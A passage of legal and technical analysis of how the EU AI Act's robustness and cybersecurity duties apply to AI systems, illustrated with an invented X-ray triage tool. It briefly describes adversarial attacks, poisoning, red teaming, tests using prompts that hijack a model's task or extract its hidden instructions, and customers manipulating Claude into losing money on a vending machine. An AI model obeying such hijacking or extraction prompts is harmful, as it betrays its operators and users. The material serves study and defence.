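Another argument comes from the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Such a model, like the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task and can become a component of many systems. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable of these models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Under Article 55, these providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article contains no explicit duty of robustness.

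Nolte and colleagues compare this with Article 15, which uses both terms. The comparison suggests that lawmakers treated robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements that they could impose together or individually. If cybersecurity were merely one aspect of robustness, one might expect Article 55 to mention robustness too.

This is an argument from silence, and the content of the Article 55 duty weakens it further. Recital 115 lists dangers that providers should consider, including unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures and model theft. It suggests protecting the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and controlling access to servers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the rules for general-purpose models, which protect the model itself, from Article 15, which is meant to ensure that a deployed system can resist manipulation. A model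 whose weights are kept secret can still misread slightly altered images.

Two further details don't fit a simple equation of cybersecurity with adversarial robustness. Recital 115 includes *accidental* leaks of a model, so cybersecurity there covers more than deliberate acts. Article 55 does require adversarial testing, but as part of evaluating the model, in a different point from the duty on cybersecurity. Article 55 is reasonable evidence that the two legal terms can be separated, but poor evidence for what either means in Article 15.

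### A partly similar line in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations in the United States, makes a similar but less sharp distinction. It places robustness under "valid and reliable", one of its characteristics of trustworthy AI, and defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, which is close to natural robustness. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns under another characteristic, "secure and resilient".

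The framework's definition of "resilient" makes this division less clear, because it covers withstanding both unexpected adverse events and unexpected changes in a system's environment or use. A new scanner could be such a change, so it would be relevant both to robustness and to the characteristic that includes security. NIST also says that resilience is related to robustness and extends to adversarial use. The AI Act has no separate category for resilience. It uses "resilient" in both paragraphs, which differ in what the system must be resilient to.

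Although an American framework has no authority over the interpretation of EU law, this one shows that the EU's lawmakers were not alone in placing adversarial examples under security and ordinary changes in conditions under robustness. A company that already organises its work around the framework would have to rearrange relatively little to match the legal terms in this way.

### Planning tests with the match

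Matching the terms is most useful to an engineer who has to turn Article 15 into a list of tasks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) collects methods for checking compliance and puts those for Article 15 under the heading "technical robustness and safety", much as the 2019 guidelines did. Four of its methods can be sorted by the kind of event each test imitates.

| Method | What the test imitates | Paragraph under the match |
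|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Extreme loads or unusual cases | 15(4) |
| Drift detection | Changes over time in the data the system receives | 15(4) |
| Chaos engineering | The failure of a server or another component | 15(4) |
| Red teaming | A person trying to defeat the system | 15(5) |

In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately disable parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. The failures they imitate are accidental, so the results belong with paragraph 4. Stress testing could serve either paragraph, because a very high load might represent a busy morning at the hospital or an attacker flooding the server with requests. The provider should record which of these the test was meant to represent.

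The two groups of tests also require different people. Testing the triage model on a new scanner requires radiologists and someone who understands how the scanner affects the image, and they can start with the research on distribution shift in medical imaging. Testing the model against attacks requires staff who can adapt an attack to its defences. Security specialists will find some of this work familiar. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats adversarial and poisoning attacks on neural networks as threats to integrity, one of the three traditional goals of IT security alongside confidentiality and availability.

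Matching the terms also helps the company write the instructions for use, which must cover both robustness and cybersecurity. Under robustness, the company could report that the system detects 60 in 100 cases with the new scanner, down from 90. Under cybersecurity, it could report the robust accuracy of 45%, along with the size limit and the attack it used. If it printed only "robustness: 93.3%", the hospital might think the figure covered attacks that nobody had tested.

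### Where the match is only approximate

Nolte and colleagues do not treat their heuristic as a test of compliance. A good score on a test of the matching kind of robustness can be evidence that a provider meets a paragraph of Article 15, but the paragraph may require more than the test measures, or something different. For example, machine learning tests usually examine a model, while Article 15 regulates the whole system.

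Both paragraphs also cover more than the kind of robustness matched to them. Paragraph 4 includes feedback loops and backup plans. If a power cut shuts down the triage software, the hospital needs another way to prioritize urgent scans, and no measure of natural robustness would show whether it has one. Paragraph 5 also covers the servers around the model, which adversarial robustness does not protect.

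Sorting failures by cause is hard when the cause is unknown. If the triage model starts to miss tumours, the company may not know for weeks whether a scanner setting has changed or someone has tampered with the images. The company can use the match to choose which tests to prepare, but the match is less helpful for deciding which duty is at issue after a failure.

Legal writers have not settled on the vocabulary either. *Regulating AI Agents* cites Nolte and colleagues on Article 15, but its own discussion of misuse describes robustness as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. It notes that this covers only adversarial robustness and discusses the non-adversarial kind elsewhere. An engineer who receives a request for "evidence of robustness under Article 15" should therefore ask whether it covers accidents, attacks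 or both.

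## The case for one robustness requirement that covers accidents and attacks

Article 15 can also be read as treating robustness as a single property, a system's ability to keep working properly under adverse conditions. A worn detector, a new scanner and an attacker are then different threats to the same property. The company in the X-ray example would have one duty, and its system's 93.3% accuracy on the new scanner and 45% robust accuracy would both be evidence of whether it had met that duty.

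### Who groups accidents with attacks

Recital 27 comes closest to giving this reading official support. It summarises the seven principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines. Under one of them, "technical robustness and safety", systems should have "robustness in case of problems" and resilience against attempts to change their use or performance. The recital puts the subjects of Article 15(4) and 15(5) under one heading, though it cites neither paragraph and names no tests. Only the heading joins the two subjects, because the text below it uses "robustness" for problems and "resilience" for interference.

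The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness more broadly. According to arc42, a website on software quality, their quality standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, defines it as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". Those circumstances include attacks, so the definition covers altered X-rays as well as new scanners. It still leaves out part of Article 15(5), because an attacker who extracts patient records from a model may leave every output correct. Other documents in the same family suggest that the standards bodies did not intend robustness to include security. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2021) lists robustness and security as separate desirable properties, and ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as a part of reliability, according to a standard on neural networks from ISO/IEC (2023).

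*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turns the AI Act into a set of tests for large language models. It groups the tests by the principles in Recital 27, so the "technical robustness and safety" group includes requirements from both paragraphs of Article 15 and from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Requirement in COMPL-AI | Provisions it draws on | Tests |
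|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | 15(1), 15(4) and 55(1)(a) | Exam questions with spelling errors, dialect or paraphrases; small edits to texts that the model must notice; checks for contradictory answers |
| Cyberattack resilience | 15(1), 15(5) and 55(1)(d) | Prompts that try to hijack the model's task or extract its hidden instructions; 14 scenarios in which the model must keep to a rule |

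Corrigibility, a third requirement under the heading, has no test. Guldimann and colleagues average the scores for the other two into one figure between 0 and 1. Among the 12 models they tested, all now old, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest with 0.83 and Mistral-7B lowest with 0.40. A combined score of 0.50 could mean 0.50 on both requirements, or 0.80 on ordinary changes and 0.20 on attacks, so they also report the two scores separately. They mix the two requirements only in the legal basis, where they cite the duty of adversarial testing in Article 55(1)(a) under robustness. The tests they list under robustness imitate careless or unusual users, not attackers.

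*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* goes further and treats the whole of Article 15 as one requirement, with no heading for cybersecurity. It divides the requirement into four parts:

- resilience and reliability, which covers stress testing, drift detection, chaos engineering and backup components;
- robustness to attacks, which covers red teaming;
- fallback, which covers handing control to a person when the system fails;
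- accuracy and uncertainty, which covers checking whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

*Regulating AI Agents* also uses "robustness" for both kinds of threat, but it covers Article 15(1), (3) and (4) in a part on performance and Article 15(5) in a part on misuse. It prescribes no tests for either. In machine learning, *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a single concept covering both. It defines robustness as how well a system works on examples that differ from its training distribution, counts both environmental and adversarial changes as tests of robustness, and connects this definition directly to Article 15.

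These sources provide less support than their number suggests. COMPL-AI and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems* both took their heading from the 2019 principles, which are also the origin of Recital 27. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems* explicitly uses the principles only to organise its material, not as a source of obligations. Apart from the ISO/IEC definition and Roth and colleagues, the sources mostly share a heading and still separate accidents from attacks under it.

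### The same harm, often without a visible cause

The practical argument for a single requirement is that accidents and attacks can do patients the same harm. On the new scanner, the triage model misses 40 of 100 sick patients, up from 10 on the old one. If an attacker altered images from the old scanner so that 30 of the 90 detected cases passed as healthy, the model would also miss 40. In both situations, the software would label these patients "healthy" and they would wait longer for a radiologist. There is little reason for a law that aims to protect health and safety to give one group more protection than the other.

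The company also cannot tell the cause from the label. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a case, outside the high-risk categories, that involved both causes. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them, and failed to recognise when customers were exploiting its prices. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Some of these losses came from poor judgement and some from manipulation. The month's accounts would not show which were which, but records of the conversations might.

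Accidents and attacks are hard to separate for some systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems* applies its framework to software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks on the internal networks of connected vehicles. A new kind of attack would give this detector data unlike its training data. This is distribution shift, even though someone caused it on purpose, and an engineer might test for it much as the X-ray company tests for a new scanner.

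However, two causes can do equal harm and still differ in how hard they are to prevent. The X-ray company can collect images from the new scanner, retrain the model and expect the improvement to last, because the scanner won't change in response. An attacker can study the improved model and look for another weakness. The company can also count how many patients the new scanner will serve, but it has no comparable way to estimate the number of attacks. The argument from harm is a good reason to prepare for both causes and to have a fallback that works for either, but a weaker reason to measure both with one test.

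### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

The case for one requirement would be stronger if training a model against attacks also prepared it for ordinary changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues made an influential argument for such a link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They looked at what happens when someone adds random noise to every pixel of an image. If the boundary between two classes is flat near the image, the error rate in noise determines how far away that boundary is:

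> d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here d is the distance from the image to the nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise on each pixel, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise moves an image with a million pixels by about 1,000σ, because the small changes to each pixel add up. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 430 times smaller than the noise, because random noise almost never points straight at the nearest error and the attacker's change does.

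Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks on real image classifiers and found the nearest errors roughly where the formula predicted. They concluded that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness, and that improving robustness to one should improve robustness to the other.

The formula also shows that progress on one kind of robustness can contribute little to the other. If the company cut the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Errors in noise would almost disappear, but an attacker would only need to make changes about twice as large. The experiments gave another reason for caution, because adversarial training and training on noisy images helped with noise and blur but made models worse at recognising images with simulated fog or altered contrast.

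Testing a model on images with added noise is also a poor substitute for testing it at a new hospital or on a new scanner. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The conditions included synthetic changes, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, and natural ones, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object.

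A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually also more accurate on changed ones, so a method can appear to add robustness when it only adds accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model's accuracy on changed images exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. If models with 94.5% accuracy at the home hospital typically reached 93% on the new scanner, the triage model's 93.3% would be a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. By this measure, they found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but did not close the accuracy gap between ordinary and changed images.

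Both studies tested image classifiers built before today's large models, so their results are weak evidence about a current product, and the benefit of more varied training data may have grown since. Newer research still gives no reason to assume that one kind of robustness guarantees another. Talluri's 2026 tests, in which worst-case robustness fell well below the average, suggest that even resistance to one attack is a poor guide to resistance to the next. Those tests did not cover natural shifts, so they are only indirect evidence about the link between robustness to shifts and robustness to attacks. Nolte and colleagues' review of machine learning research describes a continuing dispute over whether robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. If it does, raising the company's 45% robust accuracy could lead it to miss more patients at the home hospital.

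Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for a system that improves on one required measure while getting worse at its main task or on other measures. They surveyed 74 influential papers that measured properties such as robustness and fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers tried to improve the measured property, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures. Roth and colleagues say the AI Act implicitly assumes that a provider can adapt a system to meet a specification without harming its overall performance. A single robustness score would make that assumption riskier, because a provider could raise the score through adversarial training without noticing that the system had become worse with new equipment.

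*Lost in Vagueness* rejects a single robustness score for a related reason. It argues that robustness depends on what is meant to be robust and what it is meant to be robust to, so it is not a fixed property of a system. One legal requirement could still cover accidents and attacks, but the provider would need separate evidence for each.

### How much weight Recital 27 can carry

The legal objection to a single requirement is that Article 15 already separates robustness, in paragraph 4, from cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples and poisoning among the weaknesses that a provider's cybersecurity measures must address, and a recital cannot move them into paragraph 4. Recital 77, on the European Commission's website, also includes attempts by unauthorised third parties, data poisoning and adversarial attacks in the assessment of cybersecurity risks.

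Recital 27 is a weak basis for challenging this division for three other reasons. It describes the seven principles as non-binding and presents them "without prejudice to the legally binding requirements" of the Act. It concerns AI systems in general, while Recital 75 deals specifically with the robustness of high-risk systems, so a court would probably give Recital 75 more weight. It also covers attacks more narrowly than Article 15(5), because it mentions attempts to alter a system "so as to allow unlawful use by third parties". That wording may not cover someone who makes the triage model miss a tumour, since they may not be trying to use the system.

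Nolte and colleagues agree that Recital 27 in effect asks for adversarial robustness, but they consider it a remnant of the drafting process, in which attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity. They also note that the EU's Court of Justice has treated recitals as highly authoritative. A court could therefore use Recital 27 to interpret "robustness", which the Act leaves undefined. It would be harder for a court to use the recital to change the meaning of paragraph 5, which is worded much more clearly.

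The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gives supporters of a single requirement a better legal argument. As Nolte and colleagues explain, it defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or their users, whether the cause is intentional or not. They argue that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept. The split could cause practical problems because, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The certificate may rest on a concept that includes accidents, while Article 15(5) concerns attacks.

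This argument shows that EU law can treat accidents and attacks together. But the Cybersecurity Act's term for the combined concept is cybersecurity, not robustness. If its definition applied to Article 15, it would support bringing accidents into paragraph 5 rather than attacks into paragraph 4.

Both sides agree that the provider must deal with attacks, since Article 15(1) requires both robustness and cybersecurity. The dispute affects which standard applies, what the provider can prove through other laws, and which heading the hospital finds the results under.

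### One failure under two duties

A narrower version of the single-requirement view avoids most of these objections. Under this version, paragraph 5 governs attacks, but a failure that begins with an attack can also breach paragraph 4. Paragraph 4 covers errors that may occur through a system's "interaction with natural persons". This wording suggests accidents, but it does not expressly exclude errors that someone provokes.

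Suppose an attacker gains access to the hospital's image archive and alters the X-rays so that the triage model labels every patient "healthy". The model normally flags about 27 of every 200 images at the home hospital, but now it flags none. Under paragraph 5, an authority would examine whether the company had taken appropriate measures to prevent and detect such an attack. Under paragraph 4, it could examine how the software responded to the altered images. A simple check on the number of flagged images could have stopped the sorting and sent the scans to radiologists in order of arrival. The same check would have caught a broken detector that produced blank images. Paragraph 4 does not require a fail-safe plan, but a company without one would have to explain how its system was otherwise "as resilient as possible".

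The two duties need a boundary, or paragraph 4 would cover every attack and make paragraph 5 almost redundant. One workable test is whether the same weakness could also have caused a failure without an attacker. Tiny pixel changes calculated for a particular model will almost never arise by chance, so a model that fails on them has a problem under paragraph 5 alone. If an attacker lowers the contrast of the images, however, a badly adjusted scanner could do the same, so the company should have tested low-contrast images under paragraph 4, whether or not it expected an attack.

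## The case that the law regulates whole products and not model properties

A check on the number of flagged X-rays can stop the triage software when its model labels every patient "healthy", but it doesn't make the model less fragile. On a third reading of Article 15, the law requires this kind of protection. "Robustness" in the Act would then mean that the product keeps working, or stops safely, when something goes wrong, not that its model has natural or adversarial robustness. The X-ray company's 93.3% on the new scanner and 45% under attack would describe only the model, which is one component of the product the Act regulates.

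### Why a technical definition does not settle a legal term

The EU's Court of Justice normally gives a term in EU law an autonomous meaning unless the provision refers to another law for the definition. The first reading of Article 15 already assumed this. Max-EuP's *Interpretation of EU Law*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, lists autonomy among the distinctive features of EU law.

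Autonomous interpretation can remove distinctions that seem clear in English, because the EU publishes its laws in 24 languages and every version has equal authority. For example, Nolte and colleagues note that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word where the English requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15 and an "adequate" one in Article 55, a difference that could suggest two standards.

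The Court developed the rule mainly to keep national courts from reading their own legal concepts into EU law, so it is a less decisive reason to reject technical usage. A judge could hardly interpret "data poisoning" without asking what engineers mean by it. "Robustness", however, has different senses across many fields, and Nolte and colleagues describe it as new to EU legislation, so judges have no earlier definition to use. The rule does not supply a meaning, so judges have to derive one from the text and purpose of the Act.

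The text refers to systems throughout. Article 15(4), as it appears in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, covers problems "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". Article 3(18) defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. Whether the triage software performs consistently under Article 15(1) therefore depends on whether urgent scans reach a radiologist in time. The Act regulates one kind of model in its own right, the general-purpose model, which suggests that lawmakers used the word "model" when they meant a model.

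Nolte and colleagues also note that Recitals 27 and 75 refer to "technical robustness", while Article 15 uses only "robustness" and requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. The article's term is arguably wider on purpose. Staff training and scheduled reviewers can make a product more robust in this wider sense, but no test of a model would detect them.

The Act's purpose supports the same reading. Its requirements exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a wrong label does not harm a patient if someone corrects it in time. The 2019 ethics guidelines similarly described technical robustness as making systems "reliably behave as intended" while minimising unintentional harm.

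### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary of Article 15(4) comes from dependability engineering, the study of how to build computer systems that people can justifiably rely on. Engineers began to agree on common terms in the early 1980s. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the definitions below.

| Term | Definition | Example from the triage software |
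|---|---|---|
| Fault | The known or presumed cause of an error | A worn detector leaves streaks on an image |
| Error | A part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The software stores the label "healthy" for a sick patient |
| Failure | An event in which the service departs from correct service | The sick patient's scan goes to the back of the queue |
| Fault tolerance | Avoiding failures even though faults are present | A monitor notices the streaks and sends the scan to a radiologist |
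| Fail-safe system | A system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor | The software stops sorting and lists the scans in order of arrival |

A fault may produce no error until a particular input activates it, and the system may correct or overwrite an error before it causes a failure. These definitions apply at every level because each component is itself a system, and its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A wrong label is thus a failure of the model but a fault in the triage software, whose other components may still tolerate it. The usual robustness tests in machine learning count wrong labels, so they do not measure the failures of the triage software that harm the patient.

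These definitions also help explain how a new scanner in perfect working order could involve an "error" or a "fault", which was difficult under the first reading of Article 15. A dependability engineer would place the fault in the model. The model has been unable to read such images since it was developed, but this fault stayed dormant until the hospital installed the scanner. On this account, distribution shift activates a fault within the system, so paragraph 4 covers it without stretching the word "inconsistencies".

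However, the Act does not define these words or refer to the engineering literature, and the engineers' definitions do not fit it perfectly. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. If paragraph 4 adopted their definition, it would also cover the attacks in paragraph 5. Under autonomous interpretation, a court need not follow an engineer's definition of "fault" any more than a machine learning researcher's definition of "robustness". The shared vocabulary is good evidence of the kind of problem that lawmakers had in mind, but a court could not rely on the engineering definitions to settle what the Act's words mean.

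### What resilience adds to robustness

Article 15(1) requires robustness, but paragraph 4 spells this out as a duty to be "resilient". Avižienis and colleagues define robustness narrowly, as dependability in the face of external faults. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, defines resilience as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes, including those in its functions, environment or technology. These changes may be foreseeable, such as new hardware, or unforeseeable, such as a new type of threat. He also observes that engineers had used "resilient" for more than 30 years essentially as a synonym for "fault-tolerant".

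A fault-tolerant system first detects an error and then recovers from it. It can recover by returning to a state it saved before the error, moving to a new state without the error, or using spare information or equipment to work out the correct result. A system can therefore be resilient even if its model is not robust, as long as the system detects the model's wrong answers and recovers from them. If the triage software detects streaks on an image, it could prompt the radiographer to take a second scan or put the patient at the front of the queue as a precaution. Neither response would make the model better at reading streaked images.

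Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that recovers from errors without detecting them can gradually lose its backups without anyone noticing. If a second detector took over from a broken one without alerting anyone, the hospital might discover the problem only when the second detector failed too.

The word "resilient" is not enough to show that the law regulates whole products, because terminology varies even among dependability engineers. Laprie mentions a 1985 book whose preface calls a system robust if it can still deliver its service in conditions beyond its normal domain of operation, which is close to what machine learning researchers mean by natural robustness. The backup and fail-safe plans in paragraph 4 and Recital 75 are stronger evidence, because they are ways for a product to withstand a component's failure.

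### What a model test leaves out

Recital 97 describes a model as an essential component of an AI system, but one that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The components listed by Nolte and colleagues also include sensors, databases, network connections and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. Any of these can cause the triage software to fail while its model works perfectly. Even if the model's robust accuracy were 100%, the database might attach a label to the wrong patient, or the interface might show the least urgent scans first.

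Sometimes the missing component is a way to work without the software. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, which discusses the draft Act, compares a court that depends on automated legal decisions with one that does not. An attacker could halt the automated court unless it had backups that let it return to working without the software.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* classifies its methods by what they examine: the data, the model, the development and management processes, or the final product. Only one of its seven methods for Article 15 targets the model, and it checks calibration, meaning whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The others, such as deliberately breaking components or handing control to a person, mostly target processes and the final product. This is weak evidence of what the law means, because the framework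 also lists robustness among the model characteristics that assessors may examine, and its red teaming could include attacks on the model.

Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, apply the same thinking to language models. They argue that a provider cannot claim robustness by relying on the model alone, because simple variations of known attacks still succeed. They divide an application into five layers, each of which can contain safeguards:

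- the interface, which can limit who may use the system and how much text they may enter;
- a filter that examines the input before it reaches the model;
- the model itself;
- a filter that examines the output;
- the people or programs that use the output, which can check it again.

A sixth layer maintains the other five over time, for example by recording new attacks and updating the filters. The provider then sets out an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence and to known objections. For a tool that translates computer code, the evidence could include checks that do not depend on the model's own judgement, such as scans for common security weaknesses and tests of whether the translated program still works.

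A hiring tool has no equally reliable check, because nobody can test a CV summary for fairness by running it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues accept that some attacks will succeed and that a provider cannot easily know in advance how many the safeguards will catch. They illustrate their approach with two arguments but do not measure how well the layers of safeguards work.

### A safeguard that works for accidents but not attacks

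Nolte and colleagues propose that assessors examine each component separately and then combine the results. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a worn detector causes the triage model to err on 10% of images. A monitor, which is a separate program that looks for signs of a bad image, flags 80% of these errors. A radiologist reviews the flagged images and corrects 90% of the errors among them. The share of images with an uncorrected error is:

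> Remaining error rate = e × (1 − c × r)

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the monitor flags, and r is the share of flagged errors that the radiologist corrects. For the worn detector, this gives 10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8%.

Now suppose an attacker makes slightly larger changes to the images than the earlier test allowed, and the model errs on 60% of them. The altered images look normal, so the monitor flags only 10% of the errors. The radiologist still corrects 90% of the flagged errors, but 54.6% of all images end up with a wrong label.

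| Per 1,000 images | Worn detector | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 100 | 600 |
| Errors the monitor flags | 80 | 60 |
| Errors the radiologist corrects | 72 | 54 |
| Errors that remain | 28 | 546 |

The safeguards remove 72% of the errors that the worn detector causes, but only 9% of those that the attacker causes. The company might therefore meet its duty under paragraph 4, depending on how much remaining risk is acceptable, but fail to meet its duty under paragraph 5. Removing the monitor would raise the error rate with the worn detector from 2.8% to 10% without changing the model. A test of the model alone would give 10% with or without the monitor.

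Avižienis and colleagues call the effectiveness of a fault tolerance technique its coverage. Coverage can be poor because the faults that occur differ from those the designers expected. The monitor in the example has 80% coverage for worn detectors but only 10% for this attack, so a provider that gave the hospital a single figure would mislead it.

The example also depends on whether the radiologist counts as part of the system. The radiologist works for the hospital, and the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based". Without the radiologist, the company's product gives 100 wrong labels per 1,000 images with the worn detector, 80 of them with a warning and 20 without. Article 14 allows a provider to specify human oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so the company has some basis for including the radiologist in its argument. But it would have to tell the hospital that the 2.8%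 figure applies only if every flagged image is reviewed. If nobody reviews them at night, the figure for those hours is 10%.

The review is harder to count under paragraph 5 because, as Nolte and colleagues note, paragraph 4 requires organisational measures while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. It is unclear whether the cybersecurity duty implicitly includes organisational measures, although Article 26 obliges deployers to take them when they follow the instructions for use.

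### When the components fail together

The formula can give the wrong error rate even if each of the company's measurements is correct for the images it used. Suppose the company measured the radiologist's 90% on clear images, but the streaks that mislead the model also hide small tumours from the radiologist. The true figure for streaked images might then be 50%. The radiologist would correct 40 of the 80 flagged errors, and 60 errors would remain, including the unflagged ones. The actual error rate would be 6%, more than twice what the company calculated.

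The same problem limits how much the company can gain from adding safeguards. A second monitor that also flags 80% of the errors would raise the share flagged to 96% if its misses were independent of the first monitor's. If the radiologist corrected the original 90% of flagged errors, the remaining error rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.36%. If the second monitor were a copy of the first, it would miss the same errors and the rate would stay at 2.8%.

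Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies work well against physical faults, assuming each copy fails independently. Protecting against a permanent design fault that every copy contains requires separately designed versions. If two servers ran the same triage model, the service would continue when one lost power, but both would make the same error on an X-ray.

Nolte and colleagues recognise that dependence between safeguards complicates the combined assessment, and suggest a formal description of how assessors evaluate the whole system. Testing the components together would address the problem more directly. The company could run streaked images through the model, the monitor and the radiologist in turn, and count the errors that remain. This is slower and more expensive than testing the model alone, and the result applies only to the arrangement tested, so a hospital with fewer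 radiologists might get a different result.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, recommend combining the two approaches. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners and researchers to rate them. Under the requirements, auditors should state where the system begins and ends, test the model with altered and unfamiliar inputs, and check selected failures across the data, software, infrastructure and people involved. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements detect more failures.

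### Why model tests remain necessary evidence

Machine learning researchers reply that safeguards often cannot make up for a fragile model. In the attack example, a perfect monitor would flag all 600 errors, but the radiologist would still miss 60 of them, leaving an error rate of 6%. To reach 2.8% with the existing monitor, the company would need a model that erred on only about 3% of the attacked images. A large improvement in the model would therefore reduce errors more than any improvement in the monitor.

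Reviewers may also become less effective over time. A radiologist who finds that most flagged images have correct labels may start to approve them without looking closely. Article 14 addresses this risk by requiring providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

Other products have no independent safeguard. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter reads only the first 20 applications. If the model misreads a strong application and ranks it 300th, nobody will read it, and the company will probably never learn of the mistake. Avižienis and colleagues describe trust as accepted dependence, and measure a system's trust in a component by how far the system lacks the means to tolerate that component's failures. The hiring tool has no such means, so its trust in the model is complete.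 For such a product, the model's error rate on unusual applications is also the product's error rate, and a provider that did not test the model would know very little about the robustness of its system.

A safeguard may be less independent of the model than it appears. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues mention filters that use a second language model to judge inputs or outputs. If both models come from the same developer or were trained on similar data, a text that deceives one may deceive the other. To find out, the provider would need to attack the model and the filter together, so the filter would need the same kind of test it was supposed to replace.

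Paragraph 5 also covers the model itself. It mentions inputs designed to make "the AI model" err, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess the model individually, along with the training data and other components. Providers can still choose among remedies, since the required measures include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. A provider could therefore comply with a model of modest robust accuracy if the rest of the system dealt with the model's errors, but the provider would have to know what those errors were.

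A provider that buys its model from another company may not be able to find out what it needs to know about that model. Two participants in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues pointed out that the original 43 requirements neglected external components. The researchers added a 44th, which says that an audit should identify the outside models and services a system depends on, assess how their failure or alteration could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

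Model test results also remain useful when the conditions of use change. If a hospital replaces the monitor or gives the radiologist less time for each image, the 2.8% figure is no longer valid, but the company can calculate a new estimate from the model's 10% error rate on streaked images, which neither change affects.

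## Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

A provider that knows how its system can fail still has to work out which paragraph of Article 15 covers each failure. The answer affects the standard the provider must meet and how it can show compliance, but the Act contains no explicit rule for deciding which paragraph applies.

### Intent as the dividing line

According to Nolte and colleagues, the cybersecurity requirements in paragraph 5 apply if someone interferes with the system intentionally, and the robustness requirements in paragraph 4 apply otherwise.

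For paragraph 5, the relevant intent is to change what the system does, whatever the motive. A security researcher who manipulates a hiring tool without permission would fall under it even if they wanted to help its users. Someone who wears a patterned shirt to stop a camera from recognising them probably would too, whether they want privacy or are planning a theft.

The same damaging input can occur by chance or be chosen deliberately, but intent changes how often it occurs. Suppose an AI model uses cameras in a road tunnel to detect stopped vehicles, so that the operator can close the tunnel before a collision. One vehicle in a million happens to carry a sticker that makes the model overlook it. If 30,000 vehicles use the tunnel each day, such a vehicle passes about once a month, and it causes danger only if it breaks down inside. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen vehicles would have about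 a 1% chance of including one. But someone who knows about the weakness can print the sticker and stop in the tunnel at any time. The model's average error rate on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor measure of risk once somebody has a reason to choose the damaging input.

Intent works better for classifying an incident than for classifying a weakness in a product. The provider designs and tests the system before sale, when there is no attacker whose intent it could examine. At that stage, the provider can only consider whether someone might have a reason to cause a given failure, which is true of most failures.

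### What the words of paragraph 5 require

To fall under paragraph 5, an incident must be intentional and must also involve "unauthorised third parties" trying to change the system's "use, outputs or performance" by "exploiting system vulnerabilities". Of these terms, the Act defines only "performance".

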